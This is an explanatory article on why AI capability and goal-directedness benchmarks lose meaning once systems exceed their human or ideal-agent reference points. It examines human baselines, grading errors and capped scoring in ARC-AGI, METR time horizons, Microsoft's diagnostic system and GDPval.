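# Measures of AI capability and goal-directedness that fail above their human or ideal-agent reference point

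## What does it mean for a system to exceed a measure's reference point?

To evaluate an AI system, researchers give it a set of tasks, score the results, and treat the score as evidence of what the system can do or how it tends to behave. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and scoring rules, which allow researchers to compare many systems. A score means little without a reference point, which is the performance, judgement or behaviour against which the measure scores a system. To interpret a program's score of 80% on a set of physics questions, for example, a reader needs to know what physicists score, who decided which answers were right, and whether 100% was possible.

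A system exceeds a measure's reference point when it does better than whoever or whatever supplied the reference at what the measure is meant to track. Benchmarks from language understanding to the board game Go have often used human performance as the primary yardstick, according to *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026). For most of the history of AI, programs performed well below their reference points. While programs remained below them, a higher score usually meant a better program. Once a system exceeds the reference point, how its score changes depends on how the measure uses the reference.

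### Four kinds of reference point

The most familiar reference point is human performance. Researchers give a group of people the same test and use their score as the human baseline. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of about 70% for experts and 85–88% for the best models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The paper criticizes baselines like that 70% because they often come from whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or crowd workers. "Human level" therefore changes with the choice of people, even when the test and the model stay the same.

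Other measures rely on people's judgement. No person needs to take the test, but someone writes the answer key, grades the answers, or writes the program that grades them. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard practice in machine learning, in which people write the questions and their answers count as correct by design. Those answers may still be wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked six physics benchmarks. One problem asked for the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight P. A model answered P/(3√6) and the key had √6P/18, which is equal, but the automatic grader gave no credit. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, the physicists repaired 29 questions and dropped one. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0%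 to 87.2%, so about 26 points of its apparent weakness in physics had come from the test materials.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as its reference point. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and uses the time they take as a measure of each task's difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. This length is in human working time, and the model itself is usually several times faster. The timings come from people who finished the task, so a task that nobody finishes can have an estimated length but not a measured one.

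Some measures use an ideal agent as their reference point. This is a hypothetical agent that always picks the best available action for a given goal, so researchers work out its behaviour instead of recording it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed a language model in a grid of open squares and walls and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. They used a search algorithm to find the shortest routes, then calculated the share of the model's moves that were optimal. An agent that always follows a shortest route scores 100%, and no agent can score higher because no route is shorter.

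### Three ways for a score to fail

Suppose a library uses three programs, Ash, Birch and Cedar, to transcribe a box of old handwritten letters containing 1,000 words. The library's expert in old handwriting, who serves as the reference point, reads 950 of the words correctly and misreads 50. Ash reads every word as the expert does, including the errors. Birch and Cedar both read the expert's 950 words correctly, and of the 50 the expert misreads, Birch gets 30 right and Cedar gets 40. Where they fail, they make the same mistakes as the expert. Ash is therefore level with the reference point and the other two are above it, with Cedar the best, but the library doesn't know this and has to find out by testing.

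| | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words truly correct, out of 1,000 | 950 | 980 | 990 |
| Score on 100 words that the expert reads correctly | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average score on three difficult words | 0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Agreement with the expert's transcription, out of 1,000 | 1,000 | 970 | 960 |

If the library tests only with words that its expert reads correctly, all three programs get full marks. Every measure of this kind has a ceiling, which is the highest possible score, and here the ceiling is at the expert's level. Some scoring rules are designed to have the same effect through capping, which means recording every result above the human baseline as equal to the baseline.

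Now suppose the letter-writer's own fair copy turns up and settles three of the difficult words. The library can then measure ability beyond its expert's. If Birch has a 60% chance of reading each word and Cedar has an 80% chance, Cedar scores higher on the three words only about 54% of the time. They tie about 30% of the time, and Birch scores higher about 15% of the time. The score still rises with ability on average, but it is less precise.

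METR ran into this with real models. In January 2026, it estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (METR, 2026). The upper end is more than four times the estimate, whereas the error bars had historically been a factor of about two in each direction. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, it added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

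The library might also use the expert's transcription as the answer key, which is the cheapest and most natural choice. Ash then gets full marks, including for the errors it shares with the expert. Birch loses 30 marks and Cedar loses 40, one for each word on which they corrected the expert. The ranking is now upside down. This is called a score reversal, where the better system receives the lower score because it departs from the reference. The library couldn't detect the reversal from the totals alone, because a program worse than Ash would also score below 1,000. It would have to go back to the letters to tell that program's errors from Cedar's corrections.

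### Grandmasters as graders

Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* gives a more realistic example than the box of letters. In it, someone in 1970 wants to measure progress in chess programs. Programs had begun to beat club players in the 1960s, but strong players were not worried. In 1968, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a set of slides on computer chess, the international master David Levy bet two AI researchers $1,000 that no computer would defeat him by 1978. A grandmaster's opinion of a move was far more reliable than any machine's, so the sensible method would have been to have grandmasters grade the programs' moves, judging whether a program found the best move and whether it at least avoided blunders.

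Ranking chess programs by how grandmasters graded their moves would have worked for decades, because stronger programs would have earned higher grades. The method would have started to fail by the late 1990s, when the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the moves that won. A decade later, every serious program was better than the best humans, and the grades would no longer have measured strength. Nothing would have alerted the graders to the failure, since they would have worked as carefully as before and their marks would have looked plausible. They would have marked a strong move they did not understand as a mistake, just as they would have marked a bad move in 1975.

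Real chess never had this problem, because a game has a result that needs no expert opinion. Programs can also play each other, so their results give a ranking (the basis of chess ratings) however far above people they are. Programs became wildly better than the best grandmasters only about a decade after Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. Manheim points out that this change showed up in competition, but a grandmaster who only played against the programs could not necessarily have told "a bit better" from "vastly better".

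Medicine has no equivalent of a tournament, so a diagnostic program is scored on how often it agrees with doctors' labels. If it detects a cancer that no human can see, doctors will have labelled the scan healthy and the program will be marked wrong. Manheim concedes that the mistake may be discovered, because some of those patients will have a visible cancer a year later, but he thinks it unlikely that anyone will go back and check. The problem is worse for treatment. If a program recommends a drug that doctors believe to be harmful, they will reject the advice, and the outcome that would have proved the program right never occurs. A clinical trial could supply the evidence, but someone would first have to approve a trial of a treatment that the profession thinks is bad.

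Manheim argues from imagined cases, and his argument is convincing only where people have no independent way to check the result. He makes an exception for mathematics, where a proof can be rigorous whoever finds it, and he counts road accidents as a usable measure of self-driving cars. But accident figures don't show whether the cars could drive safely at much higher speeds, because the cars keep to the speed limit.

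Marro and colleagues call the general condition the "post-comprehension regime". It begins when current benchmarks no longer measure significant improvement in the best models because people cannot do at least one of the following: reliably write hard enough questions, verify a proposed answer key, assess whole answers, or tell a difficult question from a badly posed one. Manheim's grandmasters could still have set an interesting position in 2005, but they could no longer say which move was right.

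### Better than people, or saturated?

The claim that a system is "better than people" is easily confused with the claim that a test is "saturated". The first compares the system with a human baseline. The second means that the test no longer reliably separates the strongest systems and that their scores lie near its ceiling. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) built an index of saturation and left human baselines out of their definition because good baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and because models that have all reached human level may still differ measurably from one another.

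GPQA shows that models can pass a human baseline before they saturate the test. At 85–88%, the best models were some 15 points above the experts but still at least 12 points short of a perfect score, so the test could in principle go on ranking them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) later described it as clearly saturated. On some tasks, passing the human baseline has no special importance. Epoch AI gives the example of AlgoTune, which measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs. There may be a human result to beat, but a model that beats it can still raise its score by finding a faster program. Tests like this are hard to make for general ability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists creating benchmarks that measure general capabilities without saturating at human level as one of the big open research challenges.

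Systems' scores can also cluster at the bottom of a scale. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and warn that its causes include faults in the benchmark. In the physics audit, three leading models initially scored 7.5%, 11.25% and 13% on 100 questions from the PRISM-Physics benchmark. After Ansari and colleagues dropped 26 flawed questions and replaced the grading procedure, the same models scored between 85% and 95%. The auditors examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, which probably favors that model a little. But the other two models' scores rose nearly as much, and most of the errors the auditors found on this benchmark were grading errors.

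### Capability and goal-directedness

Goal-directedness is how far a system's behaviour is organised towards a goal. Measures of it usually score a system against the best that an agent could have done, so, as with measures of capability, it is unclear what a result beyond that best would mean.

Capability is what a system can do when it tries. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea et al., 2025) defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. It tests language models in a simulated world of blocks, where each measurement of a block's height contains some random error, so a careful agent measures several times. Most models did reasonably well when they only had to estimate the height of one block. When they had to build the tallest possible tower, which required the same estimates, the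 models often took too few measurements and chose worse blocks, so they were not fully using an ability they had. Conversely, a model that is bad at measuring but does everything it can is fully goal-directed, even if its tower is not the tallest.

For this reason, Everitt and colleagues use as their reference the result the same model would get if it fully used its own capabilities. In the grid experiment, the reference is instead the shortest route, which is the same for every agent. Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that this makes repeated failure hard to interpret, because the agent may lack the ability to find the way or may not be pursuing the goal.

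*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. In the paper's simplest example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of two. The paper proves that this is the maximum for a single choice between two actions, so a far cleverer animal in the same position could not score higher.

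## How do we know that a system has passed the human baseline?

To show that a system has passed the human baseline, researchers have to measure people as well as the system. They choose whom to test and how many, how much time, money and help to give them, and how to reduce the results to a single number. Any of these choices can move the baseline by tens of percentage points, which may be more than the system's lead.

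ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much the last choice matters. Each task contains a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. A critic's post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, cites a study in which crowd workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the first version. Ten workers were assigned to each task, and 99% of the tasks were solved by at least one of them. A model that scored 80% would be well above a human baseline based on the average worker, but well below one based on all the workers pooled.

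Researchers could instead report the best person's score, but that tends to rise with the number of people they test. Suppose one person in 1,000 could beat a system. A random group of 21 people would have a 2% chance of including such a person, and a group of 407 would have a 33% chance. (Two studies below tested groups of these sizes.) If nobody in a small group beats the system, that is weak evidence that nobody could.

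### How people scored 100% on ARC-AGI-2

The ARC Prize Foundation's leaderboard lists a "human panel" at 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2. The two numbers measure different things, so they don't show that people find ARC-AGI-2 easier, and its designers made it harder. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people took the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%, so the 98% is one person's score. To our knowledge, no one has scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-2 tasks that the leaderboard uses.

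For the second version, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested 407 people in a conference room. Participants received $115–150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every task they solved. The researchers kept a task only if at least two people had solved it, or one of its test grids if it had several, within their first two tries. The panel's 100% means that every remaining task met this kind of condition. The score could hardly have been lower, because the researchers had already removed the tasks that would have lowered it.

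Suppose nine people try each task, and each has an independent 50% chance of solving it. At least two of them will succeed on 98% of the tasks. Once the researchers drop the other 2%, the panel scores 100%. If each person's chance were only 30%, at least two would succeed on 80% of the tasks, and after the same filtering the panel would again score 100%. The panel score therefore doesn't indicate how well a typical person does. It does show that people can solve every remaining task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes the next version and uses a different baseline, gives this as the purpose of the testing.

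### Checking the critic's 53%

The critic estimated the average person's score on the leaderboard's 120 tasks by dividing the average number of participants who solved each task by the number who tried it. A chart in the technical paper seemed to show that about 4.8 participants had solved each task on average, and according to the foundation's announcement, about nine or ten had tried each one. Dividing 4.8 by nine gives 53%, and by ten gives 48%, so the critic concluded that the average was "53% or lower".

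Chollet and colleagues give higher averages in the text of the paper. Participants solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when averaged by task. The critic argues that the 75% is too high for the leaderboard tasks because it includes a large set of easier training tasks, each solved by about 6.4 people on average. The same objection probably applies to the 66%.

But the critic's denominator is also uncertain. The paper records 13,405 attempts on 1,848 test grids, or about 7.3 per grid. If the leaderboard tasks had that many attempts each, 4.8 solvers would mean a success rate of 66%. The totals include many grids that the researchers later dropped, so 7.3 may be too low for the tasks they kept. The paper therefore supports an average success rate between about a half and two thirds, which makes 53% plausible. The foundation has since released its human testing data, so anyone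 can count the attempts instead of estimating them.

| Human figure | Benchmark | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | ARC-AGI-1, private tasks | The better of two people |
| 64% | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation tasks | The average crowd worker |
| 99% | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation tasks | Tasks that at least one crowd worker solved |
| 100% | ARC-AGI-2 | Tasks that at least two people solved, after filtering |
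| 75% | ARC-AGI-2 | Successful attempts, averaged by task |
| 66% | ARC-AGI-2 | Successful attempts at single test grids |
| 53% or lower | ARC-AGI-2, leaderboard tasks | The critic's estimate of the average |

The way the researchers paid participants makes all of the ARC-AGI-2 human averages hard to interpret. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault, in *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, point out that participants had a fixed time, earned money for each success and lost nothing by skipping. They infer that people skipped the tasks that looked hard, so the true average could be anywhere from 0 to 66%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues the opposite, that the payment rule gave people a reason to give up early and their scores therefore understate what they could have done.

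Chollet and colleagues counted any view longer than five seconds as an attempt. Someone who skipped a task after three seconds was therefore left out of the average, while someone who gave up after ten seconds counted as a failure, so 66% isn't a firm upper limit. They also observed that most participants worked through the tasks in order, as instructed, which suggests that skipping was not very common.

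### What Microsoft let its physicians use

Access to tools and references can matter as much as the choice of average. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors who decide together what to ask and which tests to order. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physician or system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and has to request everything else from a second language model, which holds the case file. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

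In that first comparison, MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of cases correctly and the physicians 20%. The physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, but few doctors work under the conditions they were tested in. There were only 21 of them, all generalists, and they could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

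Microsoft published a new comparison in *Science* in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians scored 22% on the 304 very hard cases without references and 36% with textbooks and online references, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. EconoTimes does not specify what the physicians could consult on these cases. If they had no references, 47% is probably too low a human baseline.

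MAI-DxO's advantage over people differed widely between the two sets of cases, although its score hardly changed. On the hard cases, it was 3.8 times as accurate as physicians without references and 2.3 times as accurate as physicians with them. On the emergency cases, it was 1.7 times as accurate. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) gives the figure as "more than twice as accurate", which fits the comparison with physicians who had references, the fairer comparison for hard cases.

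Grading errors and higher spending probably don't explain the gap. Physicians at Microsoft regraded 112 diagnoses from the 2025 test and disagreed with the automatic grader on only five, four of which they thought it had marked too strictly. Nori and colleagues also tracked the cost of medical tests and visits. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, reached 78.6% accuracy but spent $7,850 per case, against $2,963 for the physicians who took the test. MAI-DxO reached 79.9% for $2,397, so it beat the physicians while spending less.

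The choice of physicians is a more serious problem. Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians rather than specialist teams, but a generalist who met one of these cases at work could refer the patient to a specialist. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* compared models with 22 gastroenterologists on 67 difficult cases with gastrointestinal symptoms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, covered 76.1% of the diagnoses that the researchers considered instructive, while gastroenterologists using search engines or other traditional resources covered 45.5%. So specialists in the right field, with references, can still do worse than an older model. However, the study measured suggestions on written cases and did not test a hospital team working together.

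Written cases may favor the AI. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a separate study whose researchers stressed that the AI worked from text alone, whereas clinicians also have to attend to images, sounds and nonverbal cues. Microsoft plans to compare MAI-DxO's assessments with those of physicians in a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

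### What researchers should report about the people

Problems like these are widespread. In 2025, Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in AI evaluations. According to a summary by Romero and colleagues, the review found samples that were small or made up of whoever was available, different sets of questions for people and models, and no reporting of uncertainty. The sets of questions also differ in ARC-AGI-2, where each participant attempted about 33 test grids on average while a model takes the whole set.

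The first step is to publish how the human baseline was measured. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, AI developers should state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. Developers should also justify any use of different statistics for the human and model results, and those with no human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of leading developers' model reports from spring 2025 with the whole standard and found that many details were reported inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

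Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault want benchmark makers to publish the whole distribution of human scores. Failing that, they ask for scores from at least two people or groups at different levels of ability, with an estimate of where each stands in the population. They criticize METR on the same grounds, because it gives only one human completion time per task.

An average doesn't show how much people differ. Suppose people average 50% on a test, a model scores 60%, and human scores follow a bell curve. The model beats 69% of people if the standard deviation is 20 points, and 98% if it is 5 points.

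### Using everyone as the baseline

Romero and colleagues propose a more ambitious remedy, which is to compare AI with the whole world population. They define the difficulty level of a question as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of all living people who would answer it correctly and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, one that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2, and one that one person in 100,000 can answer is at level 5. A system's level on such a scale would mean the same thing whichever benchmark it came from.

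Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity, so the researchers estimate p. They start from published results, such as those of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. They then give a language model the question, its answer, the success rate of the people tested, and descriptions of both that group and the world population. The model estimates the worldwide success rate, adjusting for factors such as differences in schooling and what people forget after leaving school.

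The base comes from a separate set of ratings. A language model uses a written rubric to rate, from 0 to 5, how heavily each question draws on each of 18 capabilities and kinds of knowledge. The original rubric used a base of 10, on the assumption that each extra level cuts the share of people who succeed by a factor of ten. To test this for one capability, the researchers take the questions that draw on it at least as heavily as on any of the other 17. They average the estimated difficulty at each rated level and fit a straight line through the averages. If the slope is m, the base is 10^m, so a slope of 1 would confirm the assumption.

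The bases differed widely. Knowledge had a base of about 5.1 and volume (roughly, how much there is to get through) about 32. At level 5, one person in 3,500 can answer a knowledge question, but only one in 34 million can answer a volume question. Comprehension had a base of about 1, so questions with higher comprehension ratings were hardly any harder for people.

This method is least reliable at the top of the scale, where claims of superhuman ability most depend on it. The tests contain few very hard questions, and the fitting method gives the average result on those few as much weight as the average on the many easy ones. For social cognition, the fitted line sloped the wrong way, which the researchers attributed to having so few examples at levels 3 and 4.

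The method's errors are also too large for measuring rare abilities. To check it, Romero and colleagues had language models predict a full sample's success rate from a subgroup's. On a set of reasoning tests called ICAR, the average error was 3–4 percentage points. That is small for a question that half of people can answer, but at level 2, where only 1% succeed, it would be several times the true rate. On TIMSS, an international school test, the average error was 12–16 points. The predictions correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5–0.7, while the subgroups' unadjusted rates correlated at about 0.83, so by that measure the adjustment made the estimates worse. The check also covers only the step from a subgroup to its full sample, and nobody can yet check the much larger step from a sample to the world's population.

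The scale would have an upper limit even with perfect data. There are about eight billion people, so with a base of 10, a question that exactly one living person could answer would be at level 9.9. A question that nobody could answer would have p = 0, and the formula gives it no finite level.

### Which claims survive a better baseline?

A claim that a system exceeds humans is fairly safe when no plausible improvement to the baseline would close the gap. MAI-DxO's lead over individual generalists on the hard written cases passes this test. Using references raised the physicians' score by 14 points, and they would need another 47 to match the system. The broader claim that MAI-DxO is better than doctors at diagnosis does not pass, because Microsoft has not yet compared it with specialist teams or tried it on real patients.

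OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2. Whether that matched the average participant depends on whether nine people or seven tried each task. Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%, above every average in the table, so it beat the average participant in either case. The panel's score of 100% pools several people's attempts, so it doesn't show that the model is worse than humans. A fair comparison would pool the model's attempts too, for example by giving it nine runs at each task and counting the task as solved if two succeeded.

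Claims about the best humans are much harder to support. Neither the ARC-AGI-2 panel nor Microsoft's group of generalists was chosen to represent the most able people, and the world-population scale is weakest for abilities that only one person in 100,000 has. For now, these baselines can support the claim that a system beats the typical member of a stated group under stated conditions, but not that it beats everyone.

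## What happens to a score computed relative to human performance?

Some researchers report the human score on a test next to the AI's. Others build it into the formula, so that the AI's score is a ratio to the human result or a count of how often the AI matched it. The formula then also determines how the score changes when an AI outperforms people. On ARC-AGI-3, the score for a level stops rising almost as soon as an AI does better than people.

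### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games. Each has a screen of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, and the player acts by pressing a key or selecting a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to experiment, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

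*ARC-AGI-3* reports tests on 486 members of the public, although ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. About ten people tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. So humans can solve 100% of these games in the same sense that they could solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2. Most individual attempts fail. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones used for the leaderboard, people finished the game in 145 of 342 recorded attempts, or 42%.

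The human baseline is more demanding than that figure suggests, because it excludes people who got stuck. For each level, ARC Prize uses the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. An action is any move that affects the game, so thinking doesn't count, whether a person or a model does it.

### From actions to a score

ARC Prize wants to measure how much experience of a new game a player needs before mastering it, and it uses the number of actions as its measure of experience. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for a completed level as

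(human baseline actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI that takes as many actions as the baseline scores 1, and one that takes twice as many scores 0.25. If the ratio weren't squared, the slower AI would score 0.5, which ARC Prize considered too generous. To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model on any level after it takes five times as many actions as the human baseline, so any level it completes scores at least 0.04.

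An AI can score at most 1.15 on any level. (One equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the text of the paper and the scoring documentation both give 1.15.) Because of the squaring, an AI reaches 1.15 with only 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

ARC Prize then averages the levels of each game, with a weight of 1 for level 1, 2 for level 2 and so on, so that the tutorial counts least. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI completed. In a five-level game, an AI that completes only the first four gets at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 15, or 66.7%, however well it played them. If it completes all five, it gets at most 100%. The total is the unweighted average of the game scores, so it can't exceed 100% either. The extra 0.15 on a level can therefore only make up for a worse level in the same game.

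### From second place to the median

The rules were originally stricter. The baseline for each level was the second-best person, and the cap was 1.00. By April 2026, ARC Prize had changed the baseline to the median person and raised the cap to 1.15.

The baseline changed because the old one, set by the second-best person, partly rewarded lucky guesses. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without knowing which option was shorter, and a wrong guess put the lowest action count out of reach however well they played afterwards. The change makes the most difference on levels that nearly everyone finished. If ten people completed a level, the baseline moves from second place to sixth. If only two or three did, the same person sets the baseline under both rules, so on some of the hardest levels it may still depend on one person's luck.

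The cap changed because a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still finish below 100%. Now a surplus on some levels can make up for a shortfall on another. If an AI earns 1.15 on each of the first four levels of a five-level game, it needs only 0.70 on the last level for a perfect game score. If the human baseline there is 60 actions, the AI can take up to 71.

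ARC Prize says a score of 100% means that the AI matched or beat the median human on every level of every game. That was true under the old cap but is slightly too strong under the new one. ARC Prize found that the two changes together raised both human and AI scores by only about half a percentage point.

### Astra passes the baseline

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry only its own written notes from one turn to the next. The other set-up used OpenAI's own tools for long conversations, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compressed the history when it grew too long.

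So whether Astra had passed the human baseline depended on how it was allowed to remember the game. A fair argument for the second set-up is that the people in the study could also remember their own reasoning. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

ARC Prize compared Astra's actions with the human baseline for a run that used OpenAI's tools at maximum reasoning effort and scored 98.6%. (The 99.9% score came from a run at "high", two settings lower.) Astra took fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after models could finish the games.

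Astra was more efficient than the human players only in the resource that ARC Prize counts. The maximum-effort run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games in the test set. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Twenty-nine actions or six

Astra's average gives a sense of how much the cap leaves out. On a level with a human baseline of 60 actions, an AI as far ahead as Astra was on average would need 29 actions (48.3% of the baseline), while a much better AI might need six.

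| Actions taken | Share of human baseline | Score without the cap | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 200% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 55 | 92% | 1.19 | 1.15 |
| 29 | 48% | 4.3 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 10% | 100 | 1.15 |

An AI that improves from 120 actions to 60 gains 0.75. Halving its actions again, to about 30, adds another 0.15, nearly all of it from the first five actions saved. After that it gains nothing. If the AI is this good on every level, the limit on the game score removes the 0.15 as well, so an AI that takes six actions, an AI that takes 29 and a median human who completes every level all score 100%.

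Before Astra's result, a forum user, momom2, objected that the scoring rule prevents anyone from measuring superhuman performance and comes close to a yes-or-no test of whether a model matches the best humans. The first point is right, but the second is overstated. The baseline is the median successful player, not the best one, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists many intermediate scores, such as 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 72.44% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September. Still, the useful range was narrow, and models crossed it quickly. At launch, the squaring in the scoring rule had left four leading models with scores between 0.10% and 0.50%. By November, GPT-6.2 had 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. OpenAI had already called the benchmark saturated in September, in *GPT-6 Astra*.

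Differences between top scores mostly reflect the models' worst levels. Suppose one AI matches the human baseline exactly on every level of all 55 games, while another needs only a tenth as many actions but fails the last level of one five-level game. The first scores 100% and the second 99.4%. A similar effect may explain why Astra scored lower at maximum effort than at high effort. A few bad levels could have lowered its score even if it played the rest more efficiently.

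Reasoning effort also made much less difference to Astra's scores with OpenAI's tools. Across effort settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard set-up and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the tools. The scores don't show whether effort hardly matters once the model can keep its reasoning, or whether more effort made its play far more efficient and the cap concealed the improvement.

The action counts could settle the matter, because they are uncapped. ARC Prize published a chart of Astra's actions against the human baseline for each level, and an AI that took six actions instead of 29 would stand out on it. Action counts still can't fall below the minimum number of moves a level requires, which ARC Prize estimates separately, from the play of someone who already knows the game. A newcomer also has to use some actions to learn the rules, so even an excellent one would usually stay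 above that minimum.

### Win rates against professionals

Much human work has no equivalent of an action count. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, instead compares AI work with human work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write 1,320 tasks based on their own work, covering 44 occupations from law to nursing. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other professionals in the same occupation judged whether the AI's work was better than the human's, as good or worse. They weren't told which was which, although the researchers acknowledge that style sometimes revealed the AI's work.

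The headline figure is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. In September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47.6%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

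Patwardhan and colleagues list "No 'upper limit'" among GDPval's advantages, because researchers can replace the human work with work from increasingly strong models. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* already rates AI systems against one another on these tasks. But a win rate against any fixed opponent can't exceed 100%, and it flattens well before that.

Chess ratings show how quickly. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is d points above an opponent's has an expected score of

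1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The table applies this to an AI that competes with professionals on 220 tasks, with one independent comparison for each.

| Rating lead | Expected score | Points lost in 220 comparisons | Standard error of the estimated lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 110 | 23 |
| 200 | 76% | 53 | 27 |
| 400 | 91% | 20 | 41 |
| 800 | 99% | 2 | 118 |

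A gain of 400 rating points raises an AI's score by 41 percentage points if it starts level with the professionals, but by only eight if it starts 400 points ahead. The estimate also becomes less reliable, because at a lead of 800 points it is based on about two losses, and one more or one fewer would change it a great deal.

OpenAI counts ties as wins, which pushes scores even closer to the ceiling. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives 67%, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 120 points, while counting ties as wins would put the lead at about 180. Counting ties as wins can also make models look more alike than they are. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting scored 71%, only three points below GPT-5.2 Pro, but won just 50% of its comparisons.

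Brand and Burnham still prefer to count wins and ties together. They point out that on some tasks there may be little room to improve on the human's work, so nobody knows how high a pure win rate could go. One GDPval task is to answer an inquiry about a retirement savings plan by email. If the professional's email is correct and clear, a far more capable system can hardly do better than tie, unless the grader prefers its style.

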